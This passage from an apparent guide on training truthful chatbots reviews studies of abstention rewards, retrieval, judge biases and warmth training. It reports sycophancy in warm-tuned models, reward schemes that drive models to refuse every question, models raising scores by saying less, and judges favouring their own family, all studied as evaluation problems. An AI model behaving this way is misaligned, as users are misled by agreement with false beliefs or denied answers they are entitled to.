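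In two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, self-distillation kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% for ordinary training. Freezing was less dependable in these models. Training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one component of attention.

They also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca corpus. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention only. A judging model preferred the replies over the reference answers 50.5% of the time with ordinary training, 52.3% with self-distillation and 47.2% with attention only, compared with 38.8% for the base model. It judged replies to only 200 instructions, so these differences between the three methods could be due to chance.

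Both remedies help the model retain facts it has already learned, but neither trains it to decline questions it could never answer. Self-distillation also keeps the model close to a saved copy that makes the same factual errors, and that copy has to run alongside the model throughout training. Restricting the data to well-known facts reduced accuracy from about 15% to 5% on facts the model had learned only weakly. This is another reason not to set the threshold for keeping a demonstration too high.

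### Retrieval and citation

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the chatbot needn't rely only on what it learned in training. This can supply facts that appeared once or never in pretraining, and the owner can update the documents without retraining the model.

The results still depend on how the model uses the passages. Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions with and without retrieval. Before any further training, retrieval raised correct answers from 32.1% to 37.7%, but wrong answers also rose slightly, from 53.1% to 54.1%, because the model declined fewer questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 46.5%. A passage can be irrelevant or false, and a model that has learned to answer from the text it is given may repeat the error.

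Abstention training therefore has to include retrieved documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes adding retrieved passages to the training prompts and demonstrating a refusal when the model can't answer even with them.

Citations let users check an answer. But demonstrations with a citation after every claim mainly teach a model where to put citations, and it can still cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, or invent a source. Software can fetch each cited passage and have another model judge whether it supports the claim. This catches many errors, but it slows answers, the second model makes mistakes of its own, and the check doesn't cover whether the source itself is correct.

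### Rewards for declining

Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, it can penalise guessing. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The training software samples several replies to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose it samples two replies, one that declines and one that is wrong. If both score −1, as in a scheme that rewards only correct answers, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. With Wei and colleagues' scoring, the average is −0.5 and declining scores 0, so training favours declining.

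These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training | Right / wrong / declined, from memory | Right / wrong / declined, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 / 53 / 15 | 38 / 54 / 8 |
| Demonstrations of correct answers | 25 / 75 / 0 | 41 / 59 / 0 |
| Demonstrations with "I don't know" | 20 / 34 / 47 | 40 / 49 / 11 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 37 / 63 / 0 | 52 / 48 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 31 / 21 / 49 | 44 / 19 / 37 |

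The three-way reward cut wrong answers by far the most, and the model trained with it gave only slightly fewer correct answers than the untrained model. Its share of correct answers was 8 points lower than with a reward for accuracy alone. When it did answer with the help of documents, it was still wrong about 30% of the time.

*KARL* (2026) reports that training with a fixed three-way reward can also fail by driving the model to refuse every question. Early on, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and refusals, so training repeatedly favours refusing. Once every reply in a group is a refusal, they all score the same and learning stops. Wei and colleagues didn't have this problem, because groups that included a correct answer pushed the model back towards answering. The risk is presumably greatest when the questions are too hard for the model at the start.

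Changing the reward for declining to answer affects how many wrong and correct answers a model gives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of correct ones, particularly in larger models. The tests included mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked automatically.

Long replies are harder to score. When Lin and colleagues trained a model on preferences for helpful replies, its replies grew longer and false statements rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per biography. Adding preferences for accurate replies, on top of their modified demonstrations, reduced this to 28.5, still more than the 25.9 true statements. A model rewarded for accuracy can also improve its score by saying less. The 2025 work on short and long answers found that penalising replies with few claims made the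 model wordier late in training, but less accurate.

### What remains unguaranteed

The Recall Rewrite model was the most cautious in Becker's comparison, declining half the biographies. The published totals work out to an average of about eight claims unsupported by the evidence in each biography it wrote, compared with about 18 for the ordinary model. For the other subjects, the figure was between two and three. Becker's model was small and a larger one would do better, but a user can't tell from the tone of such a reply which claims are false.

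It is also unclear how much more the measures would help if combined. Becker and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would last or increase under reinforcement learning, and Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure whether their models became better at declining to answer. Most of the evidence comes from questions about a single person, place or fact, so it is a weak guide to how often a model would still invent a setting when someone asks about a broken CSV file.

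## Testing manner and truth separately

A team that has done all this work still has to find out whether its chatbot is both pleasant and accurate. The easiest test is to show people some replies and ask whether they approve. But consider two possible openings for a reply to the person with the CSV error:

- "The library is probably fine: this error means Python found no column called exactly `name`."
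- "The library is probably fine: this error means the file is too large for Python to read."

The second is false but just as courteous and direct as the first. A rater who doesn't know Python would give both the same mark.

Raters' approval is evidence that a reply is true only to the extent that they can recognise errors. Suppose that 70% of a chatbot's replies are true, and that raters approve 90% of its replies whether they are true or false. Out of 1,000 replies, they approve 630 true ones and 270 false ones, so 70% of the approved replies are true, the same share as in the whole set. If the raters notice a few errors and approve only 80% of the false replies, the share rises to only about 72%.

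### The imitation models of 2023

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) describe how ratings of this kind misled them at first. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's replies, mostly from conversations that users had shared publicly. About 70 paid raters then compared the imitation models' replies to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' replies to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

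The researchers then gave the models Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, on which ChatGPT scored 31:

| Training | Score, 7 billion weights | Score, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions, answered by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

Training on the general conversations made the models more popular but less accurate. The scoring required an exact match with a reference answer, so longer, chattier answers may explain part of the drop in accuracy. But tests of general knowledge and coding showed no improvement either.

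The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the trained model 81%. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of replies before training and 98% after. In one published example, an imitation model's comparison of two training algorithms has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but is completely inaccurate.

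Training on more conversations hardly changed the ratings, while starting from a larger base model improved both the ratings and the test scores. The imitation models did become less toxic, which is a change that demonstrations could reasonably be expected to produce. But the raters' approval was not a measure of the models' knowledge.

### Length, layout and confidence

Raters' preferences still depend heavily on features other than accuracy. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed the ratings that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 replies in late 2023. Before rating, these people had scored the importance of factual replies at 89 out of 100 on average. But length, formatting and refusal wording mattered at least as much in their ratings as text measures of the qualities they said they valued. This is a correlation, and a simple text measure can't capture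 factual accuracy well.

Using a model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 model judges, including GPT-5, with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. People chose the longer reply 60.2% of the time, and the judges chose it 64.9% of the time. On overall quality, the judges favoured the longer reply no more than people did when the two were similar in length, but 9.1 points more when one was at least twice as long. Longer replies also differ in content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

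The judges also favoured whichever reply came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the replies, the judges chose the first position both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second position both times in only 4.2%. The five best judges agreed with each other more than with people, and their majority vote was no better than the best single judge. Asking judges for reasons didn't reliably help. When a judge disagreed with the human preference, its written reasons supported its own verdict 87% of the time.

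Layout has a similar effect. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used 30 pairs of replies, each with one reply in plain prose and one with markdown headings, lists and bold type. In this small sample, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of five model judges preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which rich formatting and fake references swayed both people and models. But in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), four model judges chose a reply less often after researchers had put false dates or scrambled titles in its reference list.

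Models acting as judges also favour confident wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), seven models scored job interview answers in two versions, such as "My greatest strength is problem-solving" and "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving". All seven gave the confident versions higher average scores, by 0.41 to 1.30 points. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a bias against expressions of uncertainty in every judge tested, including GPT-4o. The careful "may" in the curated reply about the CSV heading could therefore lower its score.

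A confident tone is only weak evidence that an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging scored 0.56 at separating right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Hedges can still be useful if they mark the answers that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when researchers who knew which answers were wrong hedged all of those and no others, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%. When the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers.

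### Making five models warmer

These studies show that manner can hide errors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether a change of manner can also cause them. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, after an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The experiment had four steps:

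1. The researchers took 1,617 conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared, balanced across types of request.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The researchers checked 50 of the rewrites.
3. They fine-tuned five finished chatbots on the rewritten conversations for two passes. The models were two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Human ratings confirmed that the models now sounded warmer.
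4. They tested each model before and after on trivia, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marks.

Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task, so the average rise of 7.4 points was a relative increase of about 60%.

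The researchers then added a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a false belief ("I think the answer is London"). This is how many more errors the warm models made than the originals:

| Added to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
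| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. Anger and happiness had no significant effect by themselves. The rows about false beliefs describe sycophancy, since the language models often gave the right answer when the user expressed no opinion.

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points, and Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in a University of Oxford press statement that warmer chatbots are "up to 30% less accurate". Those figures presumably come from the worst combinations of model and question. The averages are a better guide for a team deciding how much to worry.

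### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school maths, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

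For the most important check, the researchers trained three models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than the original models', and were always lower than the warm models'. The researchers also used a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm. This had effects similar to those of warmth training, but smaller and less consistent.

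Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that such losses may come from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests. To separate this from the effect of warmth, they say, a study needs a control model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone. They fine-tuned three models with about 8 billion weights on a larger set of shared ChatGPT conversations, one copy with the original replies and another with warm rewrites. These average changes in score are calculated from their results:

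| Test | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −7 points | −7 points |
| Common misconceptions | −7 points | −6 points |
| Medical questions | −5 points | −5 points |

On these tests, warmth added nothing to the damage from fine-tuning. This result seriously challenges the claim that warmth itself causes errors, but it doesn't settle the question. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may be easier to damage. Their questions on misconceptions and medicine were multiple choice, whereas Ibrahim's models wrote out their answers. Their sycophancy test could hardly have shown an increase, because all three models already sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

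Their other results give the warmth hypothesis some support. When they trained on examples that resembled the tests, warm replies did little harm to factual scores, but scores on a test of honesty under pressure fell by 9 to 23 points in all three models. When they matched the tone to each subject, the changes ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 20. This part of the study had no neutral control.

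Role-play experiments provide similar evidence. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), nine of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. Together, these studies suggest that unsuitable dialogues can lower accuracy whatever their tone, and that warmth is most likely to add to the problem when the user is wrong. Nobody has shown how much of this effect would remain if the demonstrations included warm replies that firmly correct the user. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed such examples but didn't test them.

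### A test plan

The dispute shows why a team needs a good control corpus. It should contain the same user messages as the curated corpus, with plain replies that state the same facts at about the same length, and the same writer or model should produce both versions. The team trains one copy of the base model on each corpus, with the same settings. Comparing the base model with the control model shows the effect of fine-tuning in general, and comparing the control model with the curated one shows the effect of manner. The PALMS control couldn't separate these effects. Repeating each training run a few times shows how much the scores vary by chance.

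The team can give every version the same tests:

| Test | What a good result shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the control corpus | The curated manner caused the change | Whether later training will preserve it |
| Blind rating against the style guide | Replies to these prompts follow the rules | Whether the replies are true |
| Prompts near to the training set | The model learned what the dialogues demonstrate | Whether it behaves well elsewhere |
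| Prompts far from the training set | The behaviour extends to the situations tested | What happens in situations nobody thought of |
| Long conversations | Good behaviour lasts for this many turns | Whether it survives longer or more persistent pressure |
| Harmless and harmful requests | How often the model refuses each kind | Why it refuses, or its rates on other subjects |
| Factual questions | How often it is right, wrong or silent on these subjects | Whether any particular answer is true |

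In the blind rating, raters see replies in random order and don't know which model wrote them. They answer narrow questions from the guide, such as "Does the reply comment on the user's tone?", instead of choosing the reply they prefer. Two people should rate at least part of the sample independently. If a model does the rating, the team should swap the order of the replies in each pair, use a judge from a different model family than the chatbot, and check its verdicts against human ones. Mikhailov and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested for family bias favoured replies from their own family.

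Near prompts describe familiar situations in new words, such as another angry user with a different programming error. Far prompts should describe different kinds of situations, such as a user who is polite but wrong, or a request to comment on somebody else's bad code. A reliable way to create far prompts is to leave one whole subject out of the training dialogues and use it only for testing. Anthropic's experiments with ethical dilemmas show the risk of relying on near prompts alone.

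Long conversations need their own test because small failure rates add up. If a model has a 1% chance of giving in to a false claim at each turn, and the turns are independent, it will give in at least once in 18% of 20-turn conversations. In a simple test, a scripted user repeats the same mistake every few turns, with growing irritation or distress, and the tester records when the chatbot first agrees. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites a test of ten models in medical conversations with increasing pressure. That test ranked the models differently from an earlier test of sycophancy, so a single score for resisting pressure may not apply to other subjects.

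To measure over-refusal, the team can write pairs of requests that share an alarming word, one harmless (such as "How do I kill the smell?") and one harmful. The team should report the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests separately.

To check factual accuracy, one person or program can extract the claims from each reply, and another can check them without seeing the reply's friendly opening or neat layout. The team should ask each question on its own, with a false belief added, with an expression of sadness added, and with both. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of most of their error rates, so a team following their design should count refusals separately as a third outcome.

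The number of questions matters too. Suppose one model is wrong on 25% of 500 questions and the other is wrong on 32% of a different 500. The margin of error on that 7-point difference would be about 5.6 points, so the test would barely detect an effect as large as the average one for warmth. Giving both models the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise.

### No hostile replies in 3,000 trials

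Suppose that a team runs 3,000 test conversations and finds no hostile reply. The true rate could still be above zero. If each conversation has a probability p of containing one, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

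That is about 0.1%. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could be hostile in 1,000 of them and still have a 5% chance of passing this test. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The limit assumes that the test conversations are independent and resemble real ones. Running 60 prompts 50 times each doesn't give 3,000 independent trials, because a problem that appears only with some other prompt would never show up. If the raters or software notice only half of the hostile replies, the limit rises to about 0.2%. These weaknesses are one reason to search deliberately for failures as well as sample ordinary conversations, although the share of failures found in a deliberate search can't be used to estimate the everyday rate.

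### Which model is more accurate?

The second calculation compares two models on 1,000 factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | 400 |
| Model B | 650 | 100 | 250 | 65% | 550 |

Model A scores higher on accuracy, the usual measure, which rewards guessing. But when model A answers, it is wrong 30% of the time, compared with about 13% for model B. With a penalty of one point per error, model B scores 150 points higher.

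The ranking depends on the penalty c. Model A scores 700 − 300c and model B scores 650 − 100c, so the two are equal when c is 0.25. If a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, model B is the better choice. In a quiz game, a wrong guess may do almost no harm. For someone asking about the dose of a medicine, one wrong answer could outweigh many right ones. A team should set the penalty before it sees the results, because it may otherwise be tempted to choose a penalty that favours its preferred model.
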